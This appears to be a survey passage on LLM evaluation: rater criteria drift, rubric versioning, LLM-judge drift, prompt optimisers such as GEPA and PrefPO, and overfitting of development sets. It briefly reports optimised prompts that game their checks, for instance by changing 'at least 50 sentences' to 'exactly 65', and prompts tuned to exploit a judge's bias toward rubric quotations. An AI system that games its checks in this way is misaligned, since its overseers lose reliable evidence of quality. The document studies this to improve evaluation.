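Criteria drift may mean that people are discovering what they want, or that they are adapting to whatever the model produces. Discovery makes the criteria better, but adaptation may simply make them more lenient or narrower. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this question in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* and compare adaptation to overfitting.

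Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs wrote criteria for a model's answers. Participants worked on three scenarios, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a pupil a hint in algebra. For each, they first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then added or revised criteria after reading three models' answers.

Many changes from this study and the EvalGen study fit both explanations.

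| Change after seeing outputs | If the person discovered a standard | If the person adapted to the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "All" items must be proper nouns became "most" | One exception does no real harm | The model often made exceptions, so the person stopped objecting |
| A dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling | An answer revealed a risk the dietitian had not listed | The rule covers only the bad diets in these answers |
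| A dietitian asked for the verdict on a food to come first | Readers need the verdict quickly | One answer happened to start that way |

Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The maths teachers' criteria about visual formatting rose from none to an average of 1.8. The dietitians' criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the second count covers only new or revised criteria, so they may have kept the earlier ones. Criteria from experts, ordinary users and language models also became more alike after all three had seen the same answers.

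This pattern suggests that the answers drew people's attention to what was on the page. But clear writing matters to patients and pupils, and the experts may not have thought to mention it. Szymanski and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations, and they did not test whether either set of criteria led to better scores.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. By the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to trust answers with more sources without consistently checking whether the sources were real or relevant.

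One way to check a new criterion is to apply it to traces from a different prompt or model. If raters still think it identifies the bad traces, it probably reflects something they care about. If it makes sense only for the batch that inspired it, the raters have probably adapted to that batch.

Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged process to limit adaptation. Experts write criteria before they see any outputs, and later review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Ordinary users comment on clarity and layout during usability tests, and language models suggest basic checks from the prompt alone. Nobody has tested the process in practice.

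*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes the opposite approach with Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from the outputs. It compares outputs to find what those with the same score share and how they differ from the rest. A rater could do the same by hand, putting traces that scored 2 next to traces that scored 3 and writing down the difference. The resulting rules must cover every case, including those they were not drawn from.

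Shankar and colleagues doubt that evaluation criteria ever become final, since new outputs keep raising new questions. They compare this to courts, where judges refine standards as new cases arrive. Someone revising a prompt can still use one rubric throughout a round of testing and reconsider it before the next.

### When developers take over from the experts

Standards can also change because different people start applying them. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe how this happened in a university team. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with three developers building a chatbot to give lecturers teaching advice.

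The developers drafted evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, looked at the chatbot's answers alongside an LLM judge's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording or adjusted the scale.

The experts couldn't rerun the judge to see whether an edit had fixed a disagreement, so they made only small changes. Some also forgot whether they were supposed to assess the chatbot or the criteria. One suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change. This would also help people revise a rubric for reasoning traces, because they could see at once which scores a new sentence affects.

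Next, the team asked experts to rate whole conversations and justify each score. The experts found this too tedious, so the developers took over, believing the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. The study doesn't report a test of that belief. A simple test would be to have an expert and a developer independently score the same 20 conversations and calculate their agreement.

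The developers also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, they considered it less important and tried another. This is reasonable for comparing two systems, but risky for deciding what to monitor. Suppose every trace from the current prompt follows the rule to accept any command that gives the same result. If raters stop checking for this, they won't notice if a later prompt revision causes traces to violate the rule.

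### Why scores from different rounds can't be compared

Suppose raters of the invented exam-marking prompt start with the rule that every step in a trace must be correct. Of 50 traces from prompt A, 30 pass. The raters then notice that the model sometimes makes a mistake and corrects it before giving the mark, and they decide that corrected mistakes should not count against a trace. Under the revised rule, 40 of 50 traces from prompt B pass, so the pass rate rises from 60% to 80%.

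To find out how much of this comes from the prompt, the raters rescore prompt A's traces under the second version, and 38 pass. Writing *m*(A, 1) for the pass rate of prompt A under version 1 of the rubric, the change splits into two parts:

*m*(B, 2) − *m*(A, 1) = [*m*(B, 2) − *m*(A, 2)] + [*m*(A, 2) − *m*(A, 1)]

80 − 60 = (80 − 76) + (76 − 60)

The new prompt accounts for 4 percentage points and the new rubric for 16. The prompt's 4 points are a difference of only two traces, which could easily be due to chance.

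Ratings can change even when the rubric stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one written by a person. Participants did not know in advance that the human idea would be the same both times.

The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were much less stable. The reliability between rounds was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and one person's score had to change by about 4.4 points to count confidently as a real change of opinion.

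Between rounds, the researchers tuned an LLM judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the idea repeated in both rounds. This is weak evidence that the tuning failed, because the correction relied on one noisy rating per person in each round. But it shows that a modest improvement between rounds can be too small to distinguish from a change in the raters.

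### Keeping versions of the rubric and rescoring old traces

Teams usually keep old versions of a prompt. They can do the same for the rubric, with a note of what prompted each change.

| Rubric version | Rule for raters | Reason for the change | Traces to rescore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every step must be correct | First version | None |
| 2 | Mistakes that the model corrects before giving the mark don't count | Raters disagreed about a trace that first misread `ls -l` | Failed traces, plus some that passed |
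| 3 | Every deduction must also name the rule it applies | Several traces took off half a mark without saying why | All |

The second version only relaxes the standard, so only failed traces should change. But raters are inconsistent, and some failed traces would pass on a second reading even under the old rule. If people rescored only the failures, these reversals would all raise the score. Also rescoring some traces that passed shows how many would now fail.

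The procedure is simple:

1. Store each score with the trace, the rater, the date and the versions of the prompt and rubric.
2. Note possible rubric changes while scoring, but apply them only after finishing the batch.
3. After a change, rescore the traces from the best prompt so far, and use those scores for comparison with the next prompt.
4. Keep the old scores, which show how much the change mattered.

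For 50 cases, this adds at most 50 ratings per rubric change. Earlier prompts need rescoring only if the new rubric might make one of them the best. Raters should score old and new traces in the same session, in mixed order and without knowing which prompt produced them.

Having raters score a few old traces again in every batch can also reveal changes in their standards that nobody has written down. If the average score of these traces rises while the rubric stays the same, the raters have probably become more lenient. The old traces need to be varied, because a change in how raters treat corrected mistakes won't show up in traces that contain none. Raters may also remember a trace and repeat their earlier score, which would hide the drift.

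LLM judges need a similar check, because a provider can update the model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. Because the items and labels stayed the same, any lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels had to come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified the change in all 60 runs. The labels are useful only while people still agree with them, so people have to relabel the items after a deliberate change to the rubric.

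## Algorithms that turn preferences and criticism into new prompts

An algorithm can try far more versions of a prompt than a person could write and check by hand, but it needs feedback to learn which versions are better and, if possible, why. People can choose between two outputs, which is quick but shows only which prompt did better. They can also write what is wrong with an output, which takes longer but gives a language model problems to fix when it rewrites the prompt.

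The drawback is that these algorithms use a lot of feedback, which most of the studies below got from labelled answers, simulated users or LLM judges instead of people. Some of the algorithms use reasoning traces, but all the studies judged the finished prompts by final outputs, such as answers or completed tasks. None had people rate the reasoning that those prompts produced.

### What a choice between two outputs reveals

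Suppose a rater sees two traces for the same exam answer, one from prompt 1 and one from prompt 2, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each prompt a hidden value, *u*₁ or *u*₂, and assumes that the chance of preferring prompt 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*₁ − *u*₂)))

If the values are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 0.41 makes it 60%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both values doesn't change the chance.

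The model lets an algorithm infer preferences for pairs nobody has compared. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, A's score is about 0.81 higher than C's, so the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 69% of the time. This inference fails if the raters' preferences form a cycle, for example if they prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity.

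A single choice carries little information. To have an 80% chance of telling a 60% preference from an even split, at the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of independent comparisons needed is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 194

| True preference for the better prompt | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

194 comparisons take more than three hours at one minute each. Ten prompts form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair 194 times would take 8,730 comparisons. The comparisons also need to come from different cases, because asking about the same two traces again adds little.

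A 60% preference can reflect a large difference in accuracy. Suppose prompt 1 leads to the right mark in 90% of cases and prompt 2 in 70%. A rater who knows the right mark chooses the trace that reached it if only one did, and otherwise picks at random. This rater prefers prompt 1 only 60% of the time, which is 50% plus half of the 20-point gap. Real raters can compare the reasoning when the marks are the same, which adds information but also lets persuasive writing affect the result.

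### Finding a good prompt with few choices

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, designed an algorithm called APOHF to make better use of each choice. The user supplies some sample inputs and outputs, and a language model writes a pool of 200 possible instructions from them. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
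2. Train a small neural network to predict each prompt's value from its embedding.
3. Put the prompt with the highest predicted value in the next pair.
4. To choose its opponent, add a bonus for uncertainty to each prompt's predicted value and take the highest total. The bonus is larger for prompts that differ from the first one and from those already compared.
5. Show the user an output from each prompt, record the choice and go back to step 2.

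At the end, the algorithm recommends the prompt with the highest predicted value among those it has compared.

Step 2 uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If *h* is the network's prediction, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) and θ stands for the network's weights, training minimises

−Σ log σ(*h*(preferred prompt) − *h*(other prompt)) + λ‖θ‖²

The sum covers all the choices so far, and the last term discourages extreme weights. Prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a choice about one also changes the predicted value of the others. The algorithm can therefore estimate the values of 200 prompts without comparing them all.

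On 30 simple tasks, APOHF found better prompts than random search and two other algorithms. On a task where the model had to name the larger of two animals, the recommended prompt's accuracy rose from 30% to 55% after 60 choices and 100% after 120. On a task about opposites, it rose from 45% to 70% after only 10 choices.

The researchers simulated these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of collecting them from people, using each prompt's accuracy on 20 labelled cases as its hidden value. They scaled the values to a standard deviation of 10 to keep the choices from being too noisy, so a prompt one standard deviation better than its opponent would lose about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real raters are much less consistent. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, pairs of people agreed on which of two traces reasoned better only half the time.

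The simulated user's choices also reflected accuracy over 20 cases, an unrealistic advantage over a person, who would see one output from each prompt. When Lin and colleagues added more noise in a related experiment on choosing chatbot replies, APOHF's lead shrank until all the methods did about equally well. The study therefore can't show how many choices a real person would have to make.

APOHF can only choose from its pool of prompts, and a user who sees only outputs cannot fix a flaw in the wording. For example, the winning animal prompt ended with a stray list of animals, apparently copied from the answers to the sample questions, that a user who saw the prompt could have deleted.

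### How GEPA rewrites a prompt from criticism

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an algorithm that gives a language model the reasoning traces along with comments on what went wrong. It can revise systems with several prompts, but the procedure is easiest to follow with one. The user first divides the labelled cases into feedback cases, which supply material for rewriting, and selection cases, which decide between versions. Then the loop begins:

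1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few feedback cases and collect the traces, scores and comments.
3. Give these and the current prompt to a language model, which diagnoses the problems and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same few cases, and discard it unless the average score has gone up.
5. If it survives, score it on all the selection cases and add it to the pool.

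When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection cases.

In the exam example, a student might write `ls --all`, which does the same as `ls -a`. Suppose the model deducts half a mark, and the comment is that the rubric accepts any command with the same result. The language model could then add an instruction to treat the long and short forms of an option as equal. Cohn and colleagues did something similar by hand when they grouped GPT-4's marking errors.

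GEPA does not always revise the prompt with the best average. The following invented scores for three prompts show how it chooses:

| Prompt | Missing option | Unusual correct command | Spelling slip | Wrong command | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one case, including ties. It then removes any prompt that another matches or beats on every case. This removes C, because A always scores at least as high. A has the top score on three cases and B on two, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. An algorithm that always revised A might never learn from how B handles wrong commands.

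In tests on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA's selection rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised it only to 54.9.

The main experiments covered six benchmarks, including competition maths, instruction following and questions that require combining facts from several documents. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that searches for both instructions and worked examples, reached 58.7. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA reached 54.9, compared with 48.9 for a form of reinforcement learning that changed the model's weights, but reinforcement learning scored higher on the AIME maths competition, 38 to 32.

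The new prompts mostly contain detailed instructions. One starting prompt contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version added instructions to look for what the first search had missed and to avoid rephrasing the original question.

All the feedback in these experiments was automatic. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people could write explanations of their scores for GEPA to use, but they report no test of this. Time would be a problem if people had to score every run. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA ran the system between 1,839 and 7,051 times per benchmark. At two minutes per rating, scoring all of those runs would take 61 to 235 hours.

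Most of those runs only scored candidates on the selection cases. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 runs on feedback cases to reach its best prompts, and only these runs require comments. People could therefore comment on the feedback cases while software scores the selection cases against reference labels.

This division of labour has a weakness when people care about the reasoning. Suppose raters ask for every deduction to name the rule it applies, but the score measures only whether the mark is right. A new prompt could make the model name the rules and still be discarded in step 4 because the marks were no more accurate. To prevent this, the score would have to include a rating of the reasoning.

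### Writing feedback rules in advance

People can also write comments once and use software to determine when to apply them. *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks that take many actions, such as moving boxes without collisions. A long sequence of actions can fail in ways that are hard for a language model to diagnose but that a simple rule can detect.

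Each rule links a type of error to a comment. For example, if the model keeps repeating an action without making progress, the comment is that it seems to be stuck. Other rules cover output in the wrong format, collisions and picking up items in the wrong order. Many rules apply to every task, so people needed to write only two to four new ones per task.

For each prompt, one language model summarises ten randomly chosen comments and another uses the summary to write new versions. The software tests these, keeps the five best prompts and repeats. After a few rounds, it also trains a small model to predict scores from the text of a prompt, so it can skip versions that will probably do badly.

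The score is the share of a task's sub-goals that the model completes. Across 11 tasks with GPT-3.5, PROMST raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.32, while the best competing method reached 0.27. On ten of those tasks with GPT-4, PROMST raised the average from 0.51 to 0.69, while the best competing method reached 0.61.

PROMST also had the score predictor in these comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of the human rules. Chen and colleagues therefore tested PROMST without the predictor on four tasks, and it scored much higher with the human rules than without them. The exact wording of the comments hardly mattered. On one box-moving task, the score was 0.90 with the original comments and 0.93 with paraphrases, but it fell to 0.73 when the comments no longer quoted the model's own response.

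The experiments scored actions, not reasoning, but this approach would suit some faults in a reasoning trace. For example, software can check whether the deductions in a trace add up to the final mark, and attach a comment when they don't. It is harder for software to detect that a trace misstates what `ls -l` does. A rule also keeps producing the same comment after people's standards change, until someone edits it.

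### Asking experts about failures

In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), Srinivasan and Menzies had experts correct a language model's rules before the rules went into the prompt. Most of the tasks involved choosing settings for software, such as the PostgreSQL database, or options in simulated software projects. Nine experts worked by email on eight tasks, and two of them covered the same task.

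The language model first proposed up to ten claims about how the settings affect performance. The expert marked each claim as valid, invalid, uncertain or in need of a change. The model then used the claims that survived this review to propose settings. If a proposal that should have worked did worse than the starting examples, the expert was asked about the failure. If there was no suitable failure, the expert was asked whether a proposed combination of settings was plausible.

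The researchers added only wording that the expert had explicitly accepted. After six to ten exchanges, they froze the rules and put them in the prompt. Experts wrote up to 19 lines in their first reply and one to three lines in later ones.

This review can catch bad advice. For example, the model advised keeping one PostgreSQL safety setting on to reduce the risk of damaged data when another, `fsync`, was off. A non-expert could easily have accepted this rule, but the expert replied that it made no sense if the goal was to reduce risk, and the researchers removed it.

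With the experts' rules, the method was in the top statistical group on seven of the eight tasks. Prompting the same model with only a few examples reached that group on six. But EZR, a simple optimiser that uses no language model, also reached it on seven, and took 0.04 seconds per trial. The method with the experts' rules still had a better median result than both alternatives on seven tasks, and tied on the eighth.

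It is uncertain how much the experts contributed, because they accepted 47 of the model's 61 initial claims unchanged and the study did not test a prompt containing all 61 unreviewed claims. The prompt also had limited influence on the results, because the language model proposed only four of the 24 settings tested in each trial. Another four were starting examples, and a conventional algorithm chose the other 16.

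The two experts who shared a task disagreed about some of the claims. One thought that the effect of changing requirements depended on the size of the change, while the other accepted the general rule. Srinivasan and Menzies kept a separate set of rules for each expert, and both sets led to the same median result. Keeping separate sets lets researchers test a disagreement instead of settling it by discussion.

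The study measured how well the settings worked and did not examine reasoning traces, but experts could answer the same kind of question about a trace that went wrong.

### Learning an evaluator from a few ratings

People may have time to rate a few dozen outputs but not the hundreds that an algorithm generates. Yang, Zheng and Lin (2025), in *PLHF*, use one round of human scores to build an automatic evaluator:

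1. People score a set of outputs.
2. A prompt optimiser revises the instructions of an LLM judge until its scores are as close as possible to the human ones.
3. The optimiser then revises the main prompt, using this judge to score the outputs.

For the second step, the researchers tried two existing optimisers: DSPy, which He and colleagues had also used in their study of tweets, and TextGrad, which revises prompts using criticism from a language model. The table shows how closely the judge, GPT-3.5, matched the human scores before and after the optimisers tuned its instructions. The first three rows give root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the last gives accuracy.

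| Task | Before tuning | Tuned with DSPy | Tuned with TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with a chatbot, 1 to 5 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| School essays, 1 to 30 | 4.75 | 2.36 | 2.42 |
| Argumentative essays, 1 to 6 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Answers to database queries, right or wrong | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The tuned judges' verdicts were clearly closer to people's. The accuracy of 0.80, however, was for a task where experts had labelled 10 answers good and 20 bad, so a judge that rejected all 30 would have scored 0.67.

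Yang and colleagues report that main prompts tuned with these judges produced better outputs than prompts tuned with text matching or with GPT-4o as the judge. For the database task, the company's experts assessed the final answers, so this result did not depend on the judge's evaluation. The experiments covered final outputs, not reasoning traces.

A judge tuned in this way has learned only from the outputs that people rated. The optimiser then looks for prompts whose outputs the judge scores highly, and these outputs may be quite different from the rated ones. For example, if none of the rated traces was both confident and wrong, the judge may give such traces high scores. PLHF can correct this only if people rate some of the new outputs, which lets the algorithm tune both prompts again.

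### Replacing people with an LLM judge

Some algorithms use no human ratings. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge to compare two prompts' outputs on the same cases. For multiple-choice questions, each output contained an answer and its reasoning. If the answers differed, the judge had to pick the correct one. If they were the same, it picked the better reasoning, so the quality of the reasoning could affect which prompt won.

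The Prompt Duel Optimizer keeps a separate record for every pair of prompts and does not assume that each prompt has a single hidden value. Its method for choosing pairs, Double Thompson Sampling, works by drawing random win rates that are plausible given the results so far. If prompt A has beaten B in 6 of 10 comparisons, the drawn rate will be above 50% about 73% of the time. After 60 wins in 100, it will be above 50% about 98% of the time. The algorithm uses these draws as follows:

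1. Among the prompts that could still be the overall winner, choose the one that beats the most opponents in the random draws.
2. Consider only opponents that it has not yet clearly beaten, draw new win rates for them, and choose the one with the highest.
3. Have the judge compare the two prompts on a batch of cases, and update the record.
4. Every few rounds, have a language model write new versions of the leading prompt.

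The winner is the prompt that beats the largest number of others more than half the time. This procedure uses few comparisons on clearly weak prompts but still tests those whose quality is uncertain.

Without labels, the optimiser had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On one task about who is telling the truth, it reached 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best method. Llama 3.3 70B served as both the judge and the model that wrote the prompts.

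The judge was much better at some tasks than at others. The researchers measured how often it picked the correct answer when two prompts gave different ones:

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying geometric shapes | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Tracking seven objects | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Working out who is telling the truth | 0.85 | 0.99 |

On the geometry task, Llama did little better than guessing, and the optimiser's prompt reached 59.8%. SPO, a simpler method that compares two prompts at a time and keeps the winner, reached 65.0%. Choosing the final prompt with labels instead of the judge's preferences would have raised the accuracy by 11.4 points. With Claude as the judge, the optimiser outperformed SPO.

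The researchers also tested the optimiser on open-ended questions, where Llama scored the final answers from 1 to 5. This could have favoured prompts that suited Llama's scoring, but the optimiser's prompts also beat SPO's by 0.09 to 0.20 points with four other judges. Ten graduate students also compared 20 pairs of answers, and on average 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher.

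This human check provides limited support for the judge that chose between prompts. It tested the scores Llama gave when provided with a reference answer, but the judge had none. The 20 pairs also contained only final answers, so they don't show whether people would agree with the judge about reasoning.

A comparison of scoring methods by Wu and colleagues may be more useful to people who rate traces. They chose prompts from the same pool using either pairwise preferences or scores from 1 to 5, and preferences led to a better prompt in seven of eight tests. The judges were language models, so the result may not hold for human raters, but it is easy to test on a small batch.

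### Using the judge's comments as well

The Prompt Duel Optimizer needs only the judge's choice, not its reasons. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), the judge also explains what is wrong with the worse output. Another language model uses this explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The judge sees the outputs and the user's criteria but never the prompts, so a prompt's wording can affect the judge's choice only through the output it produces.

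On nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the judge compared responses to up to 50 questions at once. GPT-4o answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged the responses and rewrote the prompts. The responses could include step-by-step reasoning, but the study measured only whether the final answers were right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a basic prompt | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o with three worked examples and reasoning | 0.829 |
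| PrefPO without labels | 0.839 |
| GEPA | 0.870 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.873 |
| PrefPO with labels | 0.875 |

The last three methods did about equally well, so GEPA's large lead over MIPROv2 in its own paper did not recur here. PrefPO without labels was only slightly better than a prompt with three existing worked examples. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it was considerably worse, at 0.677 to 0.856. Giving it more unlabelled questions on that task didn't help, probably because the judge could not identify the right answers.

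Even 0.839 may be higher than PrefPO could reach without any labels. It rewrote prompts without them, but the paper's description suggests that labelled validation cases were still used to choose which prompt to keep.

In a second experiment, the prompts contained rules that software can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Singhal and colleagues selected 148 prompts that GPT-4o had failed to follow at least once in 20 attempts. PrefPO produced a version that passed all 20 attempts for 82.4% of the prompts, and TextGrad did so for 84.5%. Neither method was given the correct result while rewriting, but the automatic checks helped determine the final version.

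Some of the successful prompts had changed the task. One TextGrad prompt replaced a request for at least 50 sentences with one for exactly 65. A separate LLM judge flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the difference between the two methods is more reliable than either figure.

Sixteen researchers and engineers at the company behind PrefPO rated the prompts for readability, precision and ease of maintenance. They preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's, although their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17). Nobody checked whether people would have chosen the same outputs as GPT-5.

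### When the feedback and a person disagree

These methods differ in how much a person's opinion matters once the algorithm is running.

| Method | Feedback in the experiments | Does it use reasoning traces? | What happens if a person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOHF | Simulated choices | No | A real user's choices would directly change the predicted values |
| GEPA | Automatic scores and comments | Yes, to rewrite the prompt | The score decides which versions survive |
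| PROMST | Comments triggered by human rules | No, it uses actions | The rule applies until someone edits it |
| Expert rules | Experts' replies by email | No | The expert decides which rules enter the prompt |
| PLHF | A judge tuned to human scores | No | The judge prevails until people add ratings |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | An LLM judge | Yes, for multiple-choice questions | The judge prevails |
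| PrefPO | An LLM judge, with or without labels | Yes, when responses contain them | The judge decides which prompt to rewrite, and labels or checks may decide the final choice |

The type of disagreement matters as much as the amount. If a judge favours the better prompt in 60% of comparisons and its mistakes are random, the better prompt will be ahead after 100 comparisons about 97% of the time. But if the judge consistently prefers confident wording to accurate marking, extra comparisons will make the algorithm more likely to choose the wrong prompt.

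A judge can also miss differences that matter to people, as GPT-4o did in the fertility study by Liu and colleagues. GPT-4o's scores would have given an algorithm no good basis for choosing the prompt that the doctors rated highest.

A team that uses an LLM judge can have people decide some of the same comparisons without seeing its choices. The sample should include traces from the newest prompts, since a judge that agreed with people about older traces may not agree with them about new ones. With 50 comparisons and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a small sample will reveal only serious problems. Reading the disagreements can still show whether they have a common cause, such as the judge's preference for longer traces. The team can then correct the judge's instructions and repeat the comparisons before the algorithm rewrites the prompt again.

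## How a revised prompt overfits its evaluation set

A revised prompt nearly always scores higher than the old one on the development set, because people or algorithms kept changing it until it did. Some of that gain may disappear on new cases. This can happen in five ways, shown here for the exam-marking prompt.

| What the prompt fits | Example | Would new answers to the same exam reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
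| Chance | The winner of seven versions happened to suit these 24 answers | Yes |
| Particular cases | The prompt contains the correct marks for some of the answers | Yes |
| Narrow patterns | A rule covers `ls -l` but no other command with a wrong option | Usually |
| One kind of task | The prompt works for short commands but not for long scripts | No |
| One rater or judge | The judge gives higher scores to traces that quote the rubric, so the prompt asks for quotations | Not if the same judge scores them |

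Researchers have studied these problems mostly with reference labels and LLM judges, and much less with human raters.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Suppose seven versions of the prompt would each correctly mark 70% of all answers. A team tests each version on a separate set of 24 answers. The standard error of each score, or its typical distance from the true 70%, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24) = 0.094, or about 9 percentage points. Some versions will score above 70% by luck, and the team will pick the one with the highest score.

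To work out how lucky the winner will be, measure each error in standard errors and treat the errors as independent and normally distributed. The chance that one error is below *z* is Φ(*z*), so the chance that all seven are below *z* is Φ(*z*)⁷. This equals one half when *z* is 1.31, which means that the winner's score is at least 1.31 standard errors too high half the time. The average is slightly higher:

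E[largest error] = ∫ *z* · 7φ(*z*)Φ(*z*)⁶ d*z* ≈ 1.35

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral is over all *z*. Multiplying 1.35 by the standard error gives about 13 percentage points, so the winner will appear to mark about 83% of answers correctly when it really marks 70%.

The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions and cases.

| Equally good versions | 24 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases |
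|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 16.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |

Most teams score every version on the same cases, which usually makes this error smaller. If the 24 answers happen to be easy, all seven scores rise together, and that doesn't help any version win. Only the errors that differ between versions affect the choice. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the average error of the winner is

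1.35 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the 13 points shrink to about 6. The winner's score may still be too high or too low because the cases happened to be easy or hard, but this error averages to zero.

Testing prompts on the same cases can also produce a larger bias than using separate sets. A strict prompt and a lenient one may fail on opposite answers, so a set that overstates one prompt's performance will understate the other's. The errors in their scores are then negatively correlated, which increases the bias given by the formula.

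The error in the winner's score is smaller when the versions differ in true quality, because the winner is then more likely to be the best version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation *s*, and the errors they don't share have standard deviation *e*, then with seven versions the winner's average error is 1.35 × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²). When *s* and *e* are equal, this is about 30% smaller than for equally good versions.

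### How large the error is in practice

The formulas describe a single choice, but most people and algorithms revise the winner and test the new versions on the same cases. Hu and Tang studied many rounds of this by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. They generated four new versions per round and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They used reference labels for three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving grade-school maths problems. They also scored the results on 600 cases they hadn't used to choose between versions.

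With a development set of 16 cases, the final prompt scored on average 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on the 600 held-out cases, depending on the task and model. With 256 cases, the difference was 1 to 5 points. For the bank queries, the development score in the loops with 16 cases rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

Hu and Tang then tested GEPA, the algorithm that rewrites prompts from written criticism, with 16 cases for choosing between versions.

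| Task | Gain on the 16 cases | Gain on 600 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Grade-school maths | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 cases, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. These results mean that the score GEPA uses to choose a prompt is a poor estimate of how good that prompt is. They don't cast doubt on the gains in GEPA's own paper, which were measured on separate test sets.

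A reported gain can even be smaller than luck would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 revised prompts for detecting toxic comments. They measured accuracy against human labels on the group of comments the model handled worst, out of eight groups that mention different identities. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the original. They estimated, by resampling the test cases, that the best of 36 prompts would gain 2.7 points on average even if none was better than the original. On another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, well above the 1.4 expected from luck.

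A small development set can also fail to separate a good revision from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 agents with different roles judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji revised their prompts with a method based on GEPA and compared the agents' verdicts with reference labels.

| Prompts | 24 development cases | 120 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
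| Original | 15 correct (62.5%) | 64 correct (53.33%) |
| Revised, starting with the sceptic | 16 correct (66.7%) | 71 correct (59.17%) |
| Revised, starting with the domain expert | 16 correct (66.7%) | 61 correct (50.83%) |

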